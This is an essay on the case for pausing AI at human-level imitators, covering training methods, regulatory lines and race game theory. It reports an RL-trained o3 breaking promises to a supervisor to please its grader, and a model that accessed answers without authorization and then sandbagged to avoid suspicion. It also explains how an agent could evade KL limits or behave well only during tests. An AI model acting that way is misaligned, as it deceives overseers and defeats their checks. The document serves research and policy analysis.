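# Holding back stronger AI while human-level imitators are in use: what coordination it would take

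## What it would mean to stop at human-level imitators

Many of the most serious worries about artificial intelligence (AI) concern systems that pursue goals more effectively than people can, and that people might therefore be unable to control. Some researchers think the world could do without such systems for a time. People would use AI trained to imitate humans, which would do intellectual work about as well as the humans it imitated, and would put off building anything stronger until someone had worked out how to do it safely.

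Stopping at human-level imitators raises two technical questions, whether an AI that copies people is safe and whether it is good enough to be worth having. It also raises a political problem, because every company and government able to build stronger AI would have to hold off, possibly for years, even though whoever built it first could expect to gain money and power.

A *human-level imitator* is a system that does intellectual work about as well as the people it copies, though it may work faster and run in many copies at once. A *successor* is a system more capable than an imitator, usually because its developers trained it to get results. The *pause* is the period in which people use imitators and choose not to build successors.

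### Copying people and pursuing results

*Imitation learning* means training a system to predict and reproduce what people do, without scoring the outcomes. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) means training a system by rewarding outcomes, so it can find strategies no person showed it. The board game Go offers an unusually clean comparison of the two. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained the same kind of neural network both ways in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017).

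The imitator learned from records of expert games. Each example paired a board position with the move the expert chose. The network assigned a probability to every possible move, and training adjusted its internal numbers to make the expert's move more probable, without rewarding the network for winning.

The RL program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. It started with random moves and played against itself. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, and this search usually found a stronger move than the network would have picked without it. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices more closely and to predict the winner more accurately, with a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1. The improved network made later searches stronger, and this cycle continued for 4.9 million games over about three days.

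Although the imitator was better at predicting human professionals' moves, the self-taught program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It also came to prefer some corner sequences that professionals had not known. Silver and colleagues took this as a hint that the program was playing a qualitatively different game from humans.

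Go is well suited to RL because the rules are fixed, it is always clear who won, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. Most jobs are not like that. But the gap between imitation learning and RL has a general cause, which is that the two methods penalize different things. Write π(a|s) for the probability that a system gives to action *a* in situation *s*. Imitation learning adjusts the system to maximize the average of log π(a|s) over recorded human choices. A system scores highest when its probabilities match the humans' exactly, so shifting probability from the usual human move to a better one lowers its score, just as shifting it to a worse one would. RL instead maximizes expected reward, which doesn't depend on matching humans, so training keeps favoring better actions even after the system reaches human level.

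The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) calls it a common confusion to expect an imitator to outperform its expert. Imitators are generally not designed to do so, although the survey lists methods that add a mechanism to correct the expert's errors.

Even without such additions, an imitator can end up somewhat better than the people it copies. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models only to predict the text of human game records, using players at or below a chosen skill rating. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached about 1500. Different players make different mistakes, so the most common move among them is often better than the one any single player would have chosen. Setting a model to pick its most probable move nearly every time therefore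 works like taking a vote among the players.

Zhang and colleagues also found limits to this. If a model chooses moves in the same proportions as the players in its data, its expected result is the average of theirs, which cannot be better than the best player's. Their model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players even with the voting effect, which they link to a lack of diversity in the data. An imitator can thus avoid the individual errors of the people it learned from, but doing so doesn't let it discover what none of them knew.

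Silver and Sutton (2025) go further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, arguing that imitation alone likely cannot produce superhuman ability across many important subjects, because new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from human data. They suggest that an AI trained on the thinking of 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and moving beyond those terms took experiments. Both men are leading figures in RL and are arguing for it, so they are not neutral, but their evidence extends beyond Go. AlphaProof, a mathematics program, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated 100 million more by trial and error, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Results like these help explain why today's leading models are no longer pure imitators.

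### The safety claim

The case for stopping at imitators relies heavily on an argument in Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would accept everyone's extinction. An AI that seized control and then let humanity die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, whereas an advanced imitator should be a good one. Training pushes an imitator towards a safe target. Long-term planning agents of the kind RL can produce have no such target, because their developers train them to be as competent as possible. Cohen and Hutter reply to six opposing arguments from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and others, most of which describe how some process inside the imitator could develop its own aims and take over its behavior. Their claim also covers only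 extinction. An imitator no more dangerous than a person could still commit fraud or help to fight a war.

### Safe imitators do not stop anyone else

If the claim is right, a laboratory that runs only imitators has made its own systems safe but has done nothing about what other laboratories are building. Cohen and Hutter accept this and conclude that restricting the spread of long-term planning agents will be necessary. They warn regulators that imposing heavy rules on the safer algorithms as well could stall that effort.

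In 2019, Michael Cohen sketched a system that would watch groups of people working at computers, learn which keys they press in response to what they see, and then run the same number of imitators at much faster than human speed. He asked whether enough of these imitators could prevent dangerous AI from appearing elsewhere, either by bringing about global coordination and policing or by forming a single controlling power. Even if they could, he added, someone would have to convince every serious laboratory to stick to imitating humans because running a superhuman system was unconscionably dangerous. He thought this was not trivial, but not hopeless either.

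From the start, the proposal contained two different hopes: that others would agree to hold back, or that the owner of the imitators would become strong enough not to need their agreement.

### Waiting together or staying ahead

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who questioned Cohen closely about his proposal, set out these hopes more systematically in the same year. He collected five "success stories", accounts of how the development of AI might end well, and compared what each assumes. The entries below are his. "Lead" means how much more capable the safe AI must be than its competitors. The column on lost capability shows whether the story still works if safety measures make the AI weaker than an unsafe one built with the same resources.

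| Story | What the AI does | Lead needed | Assumes strong global coordination | Tolerates lost capability | Difficulty of making it safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | Takes over the world and runs it according to human values | High | No | Yes | Very high |
| Pivotal Tool | Performs one limited but decisive act, then waits for instructions | High | No | Yes | Medium |
| Corrigible Contender | Serves its users' wishes in competition with other AIs | None | No | No | High |
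| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Improves life while the world holds back stronger AI | None | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Research Assistant | Helps a leading project to extend its lead | Low | No | Some | Low |

The two stories at the bottom are the easiest to make safe and the best fit for human-level imitators, but they require very different things of the rest of the world.

In the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver story, the major powers agree to limit the development or deployment of AI, which gives researchers time to learn how to make a system both highly capable and very safe. Meanwhile, people use weaker, relatively safe AI to cure diseases and solve pressing technical problems. This is very close to the pause as defined above. Because nobody is supposed to be racing, the story requires no lead, and the owner of a safe but weaker system is at little disadvantage. The difficulty lies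 entirely in coordination, and this is the only story with a "yes" in that column.

How much coordination it would take is less settled than the table suggests. Rohin Shah, the researcher whom Dai credited with the story, thought the world might not need very strong coordination if safe AI turned out to be about as competitive as the alternatives, but would need it if powerful unsafe AI turned out to be really easy to build. The record of RL is evidence against the first possibility. If trial and error is what carries a system past human ability, imitators will fall behind wherever somebody is free to use it, and a rival who wants the extra capability will not choose imitators just because they are safe.

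The Research Assistant story does not require a treaty. A project that is already somewhat ahead widens its lead by using its AI to research safety or capabilities, or to earn money for more computing power and staff. Human imitation is one of Dai's examples of such an assistant. The assistant then helps bring about one of the more definitive outcomes, such as a system that the leader finally trusts enough to build, or a decisive act that stops everyone else. Any pause before that lasts only as long as the lead does. Safety measures that weaken the assistant reduce that lead, which is presumably why Dai wrote "some" in the column on lost capability.

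These entries are one person's judgments, and "low" does not specify a number of months. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives rough durations for a similar range of situations. Plan A supposes strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled rise in capability. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team does what it can with limited computing power inside a company that has little interest in the problem. These figures describe scenarios and are not measurements. If they are roughly right, cooperation between states allows more than ten times as long as even the longest company lead, so a plan that requires years of waiting cannot depend on one company being ahead.

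A developer can also lose its lead suddenly through theft. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argued that AI companies should pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a very powerful system partway through its development, and the companies would no longer have time to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

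Two recent proposals call for countries to hold back stronger AI together. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended that the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. According to an early news report, Axios' *First look* (2026), the authors want a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries keep scaling up, slowly and safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is stricter and proposes a halt until development can go ahead safely. Both proposals concern the development of superintelligence in general, while a pause at human-level imitators would stop that development at a particular point, well before superintelligence.

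Whichever route they prefer, people who want to hold successors back have only a few ways to do it. Companies can pause alone, on condition that others follow, or together under a shared rule. Governments can track and limit the specialized chips used to train large models. They can also restrict research into methods that make stronger systems possible or cheaper to build, and companies and scientific journals might help with this. States can bind each other by agreement and their own developers by law. Finally, one cautious company or country can try to get so far ahead that it can stop everyone else. This is Dai's Pivotal Tool, and it needs a far larger lead than his Research Assistant. Each of these options needs a rule for telling an imitator from a successor. Such a rule is harder to write than the example of Go suggests, since one Go network learned only from people and the other only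 from playing itself.

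## Where the line between imitator and successor would be drawn

The leading AI models of December 2026 have learned both from people and from the results of their own attempts at tasks. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, most of it written by people. This stage, *pretraining*, is a form of imitation learning, and it produces a *base model*. Developers then train the base model further, increasingly with RL on tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The finished models outperform people at many tasks.

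A rule against successors would have to sort these mixtures. It could go by how developers trained a system, how independently the system acts, what it can do in tests, or how much computing its training used. Each criterion would forbid a different set of systems, and outsiders could check some criteria much more easily than others.

### How much of the training is RL

OpenAI got from GPT-1 to GPT-4 largely by doing a million times more pretraining, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Companies have since shifted towards doing large amounts of reinforcement learning (RL) on top of a base model.

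The clearest public figure for the resulting mix comes from Cursor, which makes programming tools. Its Composer 2.5 model starts from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the compute (the computing used for training) went into "additional training and RL". The additional training probably includes more text prediction, as it did for Composer 2, so RL's share is at most 85%. For the earlier Composer 1.5, the vendor blog Digital Applied reports that the training after pretraining took more compute than pretraining itself.

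Cursor specializes in code, which suits RL unusually well, so the share may be lower in general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not seem to have published a figure for GPT-6, Claude or Gemini, but there is indirect evidence. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o, which would mean that 18 months of gains came from later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3 on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Their losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of that gain came from RL.

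It is unclear whether the RL share will keep rising. In the small models of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best RL share rose with the budget. In the mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best RL share rose with the budget at first and then fell, and pretraining always received the largest share. Neither result gives a natural percentage at which a model stops being an imitator.

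### What RL changes in a model

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that RL does more than make models better at the same job, so a developer's choice of training method may matter. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, took versions of o3 saved at different points in one RL run without safety training. They tested whether a model's behavior depended on what it believed its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, would reward.

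To change those beliefs, they trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and faced a programming task that it could finish only by using that tool.

The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, Højmark and colleagues report rates of 87% and 9%. Further RL had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would score well. In separate coding tests, the influence of the grader's preferences also grew over the run, while the influence of other authorities' preferences changed little.

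The size of the effect varied between tests, and OpenAI did not release these versions. The early version had already been through some RL, so the comparison is between less and more RL and doesn't identify a safe amount. Still, it supports the reasoning behind drawing the line by training method, since RL seems to change what a model aims at as well as how well it performs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which might eventually help a regulator separate worrying kinds of RL from harmless ones.

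### A line drawn by training method

The simplest line would allow imitation learning and forbid RL. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose regulating a narrower category, long-term planning agents. They are most worried about RL agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do. If such an agent aims to maximize its reward, and people might withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop if it gets the chance. They argue that other long-term planners have similar incentives to deceive people and escape their control.

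Regulators usually test dangerous products first, but Cohen and colleagues think tests are unlikely to reveal dangerous tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) explains why. A fully realistic test could itself do irreversible harm, while an agent might recognize an artificial test and behave well until it was over. It could also behave well until some date by which its owners would have deployed it. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

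The rule depends heavily on what "sufficiently capable" means. In a passage that Osogami quotes, the proposal counts a system as dangerously capable if its developers used enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities. Osogami points out that the proposal doesn't say how much is enough, and that training compute is the only specific criterion it offers. So a rule that starts with method also relies on size. It also needs a definition of "long-term", because much of today's RL rewards tasks that finish within hours.

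This line has the advantage of applying before anyone runs the finished system. But an outsider needs the training code and records to check it, because a finished model's weights don't identify the method that produced them. Even the records may not show a clear boundary. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares the usual sequence of stages with a unified procedure that mixes the earlier stage's data into the RL updates. On a set of puzzles, the unified procedure was more accurate at small and large budgets. If developers adopt it widely, there will be no point in training at which imitation stops and RL starts.

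### A line drawn by agency

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, would instead separate systems that act from systems that only explain. Their proposed "Scientist AI" combines a world model, which generates theories that might explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions and gives a probability for each answer. If asked about a proposed experiment, the system would estimate the likely results, and someone else would decide whether to run it.

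A forecast can change the thing it forecasts, as when a prediction about an election influences voters. To keep the system from steering events this way, its users can ask what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. Its training objective also doesn't depend on the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues want to use it to speed up science, to check the actions of riskier AI agents before they happen, and to help people build superintelligence more safely later.

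A rule based on agency would forbid human-level imitators. People pursue goals, protect themselves and sometimes deceive each other, and a good imitation of a person would do the same. Bengio and colleagues want their system, Scientist AI, to explain human behavior, not copy it. Michael Cohen, one of those colleagues, had earlier argued that imitators are safe, but his argument covered only the risk of extinction, so the two positions are compatible. They still lead to different rules. A Scientist AI that understood the world far better than any person would count as a successor under a rule based on ability, but a rule based on agency would allow it.

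Agency also depends on how people use a system. Somebody could ask a pure predictor which action would most likely achieve a goal, take that action, report what happened and ask again. A short program could run that loop. The program and predictor together would then behave like an agent with the predictor unchanged, so inspecting the predictor alone wouldn't reveal the agency.

Osogami proposes regulating the actions themselves. His basic rule limits how many steps an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, agents may take *T*. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, a limit on autonomous steps, and evidence from shorter sequences. The count could leave out steps with little outside effect, such as generating a single word.

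An operator can count an agent's actions without understanding everything in the world around the agent. The limit could also restrict agents already in use, since Cursor advertises that Composer 2.5 stays on track through hundreds of *tool calls*, or uses of outside software. But an outside inspector would need complete logs, and an employee could satisfy the rule on paper by approving every request without checking it. Reasoning from short sequences of actions to longer ones is also least reliable for an agent that waits before doing harm, which is one of the dangers Osogami raises.

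### A line drawn by measured capability

Companies already use tests to set limits for themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers use their safety frameworks to specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. An evaluator can test for this capability by having novices attempt a simulated version of the work with and without the model and comparing their success rates.

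A similar line at human level would have the advantage of applying to a system however it became capable. It would be hard to place, because the same model can be far better than people at mathematics and worse at something else. It would also need better tests than exist now. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations are "not on track for the role they are expected to play". Models can also hide their abilities. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious.

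In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss as a shared measure. As Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, summarizes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a reply favoring loss over compute because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently, which a compute limit would miss.

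A limit on loss, however, is a poor way to stop at imitators. Loss measures how well the base model predicts text, so a limit used alone would hold back imitation, the part of training that the pause is meant to permit. Kaplan notes that loss doesn't depend on the RL stage at all. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a loss limit would encourage companies to get more out of RL, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Some proposals restrict research too, partly for this reason.

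Outsiders would also have trouble checking a limit on loss. OpenAI measured loss on code from its own systems (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Other companies can't repeat that measurement without the code, so a common limit would need a shared set of test material that no model had seen in training.

### A line drawn by training size

Regulators can measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Pretraining takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of words or word fragments it trains on. Osogami uses this formula to estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the 2025 draft treaty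 to prevent superintelligence also sets numerical training limits.

A limit on training compute is probably the easiest line for outsiders to check, since large training runs need many chips, but it is less good at separating imitators from successors. A pure imitator and a long-term planner can use the same number of FLOP, and capability no longer follows training compute closely. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have allowed most of that year's Claude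 models.

### Cases that fall between the lines

Four kinds of system show how much the choice of rule matters. The entries below are judgments about whether each rule would identify a system that had passed human level.

| System | Training method | Agency | Measured capability | Training size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator tuned with RL but held near its base model | Yes, unless the rule exempts it | Only if it acts alone for long | If tests reveal the gain | Only if total training is large |
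| Imitator distilled from a stronger model | Only if the rule covers the source of the data | Only if it acts alone for long | If tests are good enough | Only if the stronger model's training counts |
| A thousand fast copies working together | No | Only if the rule counts joint actions | Only if someone tests the group | No |
| Imitator given search or tools | No | If it acts alone for long | Only if tests include the same tools | No |

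Developers often keep a model close to its base model during RL by penalizing it for straying. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[π(a|s)/β(a|s)] over the actions the tuned model takes, where π is the tuned model and β is the base model. It grows when the tuned model often does things that the base model would rarely do. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A limit of 10 nats would let the tuned model always do something that the base model would do about once in 22,000 tries.

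Letting developers use RL as long as the resulting model stays within a set KL divergence of an imitator can fail to keep the model close to human behavior, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the imitator, being uncertain, assigns it a tiny probability. A tuned model that matches the imitator exactly, including on that action, has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

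The paper's main theorem shows how an RL agent could exploit that uncertainty. It applies to an ideal imitator that keeps every hypothesis its data have not ruled out and gives more weight to simpler ones. For any hypothesis about how people behave, there is a slightly longer one in which they behave that way until some unprecedented event and then start maximizing reward. Both fit the past equally well. If the addition takes Δ bits to describe, the imitator must give the longer hypothesis at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. An RL agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue nearly maximal reward. Its total KL divergence from the imitator has an upper bound that depends on Δ but not on how long the agent continues. More human data help very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

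The same paper includes an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. A tuned copy played a teacher and earned reward when a student, played by the untuned model, replied in a positive tone. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student said nothing back, which counted as neutral and earned the teacher half the maximum reward each time. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the untuned teacher 89% of the time, and still did 85% of the time when the budget was 10 nats.

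In the experiment, a tuned model used a small KL budget to switch to simple behavior that its human examples would hardly ever contain. That behavior, a teacher staying silent, was harmless, and the models were too weak to test the whole theory. The theorem itself concerns an idealized reasoner that no computer could run. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis allows and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Keeping a model close to that imitator would work in theory, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Until someone does, a small KL distance isn't good evidence that a model still behaves like a person.

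A model can be *distilled* from a stronger one, which means training it to imitate the stronger model's outputs. The training code and objective look like those of ordinary imitation learning. AlphaGo Zero already blurred the line between imitator and successor by imitating its own search. Osogami describes a language-model version, in which an agent searches for a good sequence of steps and then trains on it until the model can produce the whole sequence at once.

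A rule based on method therefore has to specify whom a system may imitate. Cohen and Hutter's safety argument depends on the target being human, so it doesn't cover a system that imitates a long-term planning AI. Enforcing the rule requires tracing where training data came from, which is difficult when text carries no reliable mark of its author. The rule also affects developers who don't intend to distill another model, since the text they collect from the internet now includes the output of RL-trained models.

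A thousand imitators running at ten times human speed could do ten thousand person-years of work in a year, yet each one might pass every test for a human-level system. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI that only imitates human goals and ways of thinking could still reach superhuman ability by running many instances in parallel and sharing information quickly between them. Osogami would count the linked actions of cooperating agents together, but he has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance. To keep AI at human level, a restraint would need to limit the number and speed of copies as well as the ability of each.

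Language models gain from search, as AlphaGo Zero did, when someone generates many answers and keeps the best. This selects for results without further training, so a ban on RL would not cover it. It can also satisfy a KL limit, because picking the best of *N* answers makes any given answer at most *N* times as likely as before. Even the best of 22,000 stays within 10 nats of the base model. Limits on computing during use might help, but Osogami lists several problems with them, including that agents can store results from one run and reuse them in another.

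### Freezing or rolling back

RL-trained models are already in wide use, so a pause in December 2026 would mean either freezing AI at its present level or going back to models that are closer to imitators.

A freeze is easier to describe because regulators could define the limit by comparison with existing models, but they would have to decide which ones count. Anthropic revealed in December that it had three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November, and 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above the company's best public model. Outsiders could not have based a limit on a model they didn't know about. A freeze would also leave RL-trained systems in use, and the argument that imitators are safe doesn't cover them.

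A rollback would fit that argument better, but users would lose a good deal of capability. The 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 roughly indicates how much, although GPT-4o was not a pure imitator either. Developers might not have to return to the imitators of 2024. Cotra and Denain calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, so an imitator built today could be considerably better than an old one if its training text were still mostly human.

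The permitted imitators would be the starting material for successors, because developers make an RL-trained model by training a base model further. Cursor did this with a base model that another company had released publicly. Anyone with a copy of such a model, enough chips and suitable tasks could do the same, so a rollback would have to control what people do to imitators after their release.

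## Why rivals race past a safe stopping point

A pause depends on everyone who could build a successor choosing not to. A company or government can sincerely believe that a successor would be dangerous and still build one, because it expects that a rival will if it doesn't. *Game theory*, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that reasoning works.

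### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

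A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe system and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe system, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let *D* be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its system would then be safe with a probability of about *s* − *D*, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The rival has no reason to overtake as long as

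*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

Safety can't go above 1, so the leader can sustain a safety level of at most the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for any number of teams, with *D* as the gap between the top two.

Suppose *D* is 0.3, so the rival would have to give up 0.3 of the safety scale to catch up. If *e* is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If *e* is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If *e* is 0.2, *D*/*e* is 1.5, so the leader can take every precaution. The rival could still overtake with a system that had a 70% chance of being safe, but its expected payoff would be 0.7, compared with 0.8 if it let the leader succeed.

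If we take full safety to mean staying with imitators until someone knows how to build a successor safely, the leader does this only if *D* is at least as large as *e*. All three leaders dislike disaster equally, but the first two cut corners because a more cautious choice would tempt the rival to overtake with something even more dangerous.

### More competitors and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the chance of disaster when teams know less about each other. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. A larger μ makes winning depend more on capability and less on skimping on safety. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

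| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team's own lack of safety harms it only if it wins, and it wins less often against more competitors, so it expects less harm from cutting corners. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

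In the model, disaster is least likely when nobody knows anyone's capability, because no team can tell that a rival is close behind. This complicates a pause, since the parties to an agreement need to check on each other. But the model describes teams without an agreement, so it isn't an argument against inspections that come with enforceable limits. It does suggest that publishing everyone's progress before any limits exist could make the race worse. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

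The number of teams is also hard to control. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading companies in the US but a changing group of dozens in China. Most of the Chinese companies are not at the frontier, but if everyone's capability is public, a leader has to worry about whichever competitor is closest, and that can change with each new model.

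### Two different games

In the race model, a team that hates its rival as much as possible considers losing to that rival at least as bad as a disaster. Many people would consider human extinction far worse than defeat, and ranking the outcomes that way can change the kind of game the rivals are playing.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by building stronger AI first, whatever the other does, so both build even though both would have preferred mutual restraint. In a *stag hunt*, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and builds only if it expects the other to build. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each hunter wants the stag, but will go after a hare if he doubts that the others will help.

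The same two rivals can be in either game, depending on how dangerous they think a successor would be. Let victory be worth 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −4. If both hold back, each expects 0.5, since it has an even chance of being first to build a safe system later. If both build now, each is equally likely to come first. Let *p* be the chance that the first successor escapes control. The entries below are one side's expected payoffs, and the other side's are the same with the roles reversed.

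| Choice | *p* = 5%, rival holds back | *p* = 5%, rival builds | *p* = 20%, rival holds back | *p* = 20%, rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.50 | −0.80 |
| Build | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.00 | −0.40 |

At a 5% chance of catastrophe, building has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20% it is a stag hunt, because building is better only if the rival builds too. The switch comes at *p* = 10%, where building alone has a payoff of (1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 0.5, the same as mutual restraint. If the payoff from catastrophe were −*C* instead of −4, the switch would come at *p* = 0.5/(1 + *C*). A government that thought extinction no worse than defeat (*C* = 0) would prefer mutual restraint to building alone only if the danger were above 50%, while for one with *C* = 9 the threshold would be 5%.

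Even in the stag hunt, holding back requires some trust. At *p* = 20%, it is the better choice only for a side that thinks there is at least a 44% chance its rival will hold back too. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) illustrate what they call a trust dilemma with payoffs more favorable to restraint: 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for building alone, 1 for a mutual race, and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, 11% confidence is enough. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the trust a pause needs depends on how much each side thinks it would gain from restraint.

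Katzke and Futerman also explain how a government could see the danger and still race. Suppose the US thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will choose the 10% risk. Evidence that its own project is risky won't change that choice unless it raises the US estimate above 20%. The choice would also change if the US became convinced that China was less than 10% likely to build, which is why Katzke and Futerman emphasize ways for each state to verify the other's restraint.

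Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add two things to this picture. Racing makes a state more likely to win, and one state may start ahead. In their model, a state that pauses takes every precaution, while a state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Catastrophe is again worth −*C*. For equally matched states, with the winner taking everything and little uncertainty about what success requires, their formulas give the following ranges:

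- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

If losing is less disastrous and the loser keeps 30% of the value of victory, the game is a stag hunt for values of *C* from about 0.8 to 5.9. Anything that reassures states about what happens to them if they lose would therefore make restraint easier.

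A large lead makes the leader more willing to pause, but it can make the follower less willing. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both behave the same way. It will pause, even alone, once *C* reaches about 1.4. The other state won't join it until *C* reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its only good chance of overtaking. If the leader pauses first, it could therefore give the follower a reason to speed up.

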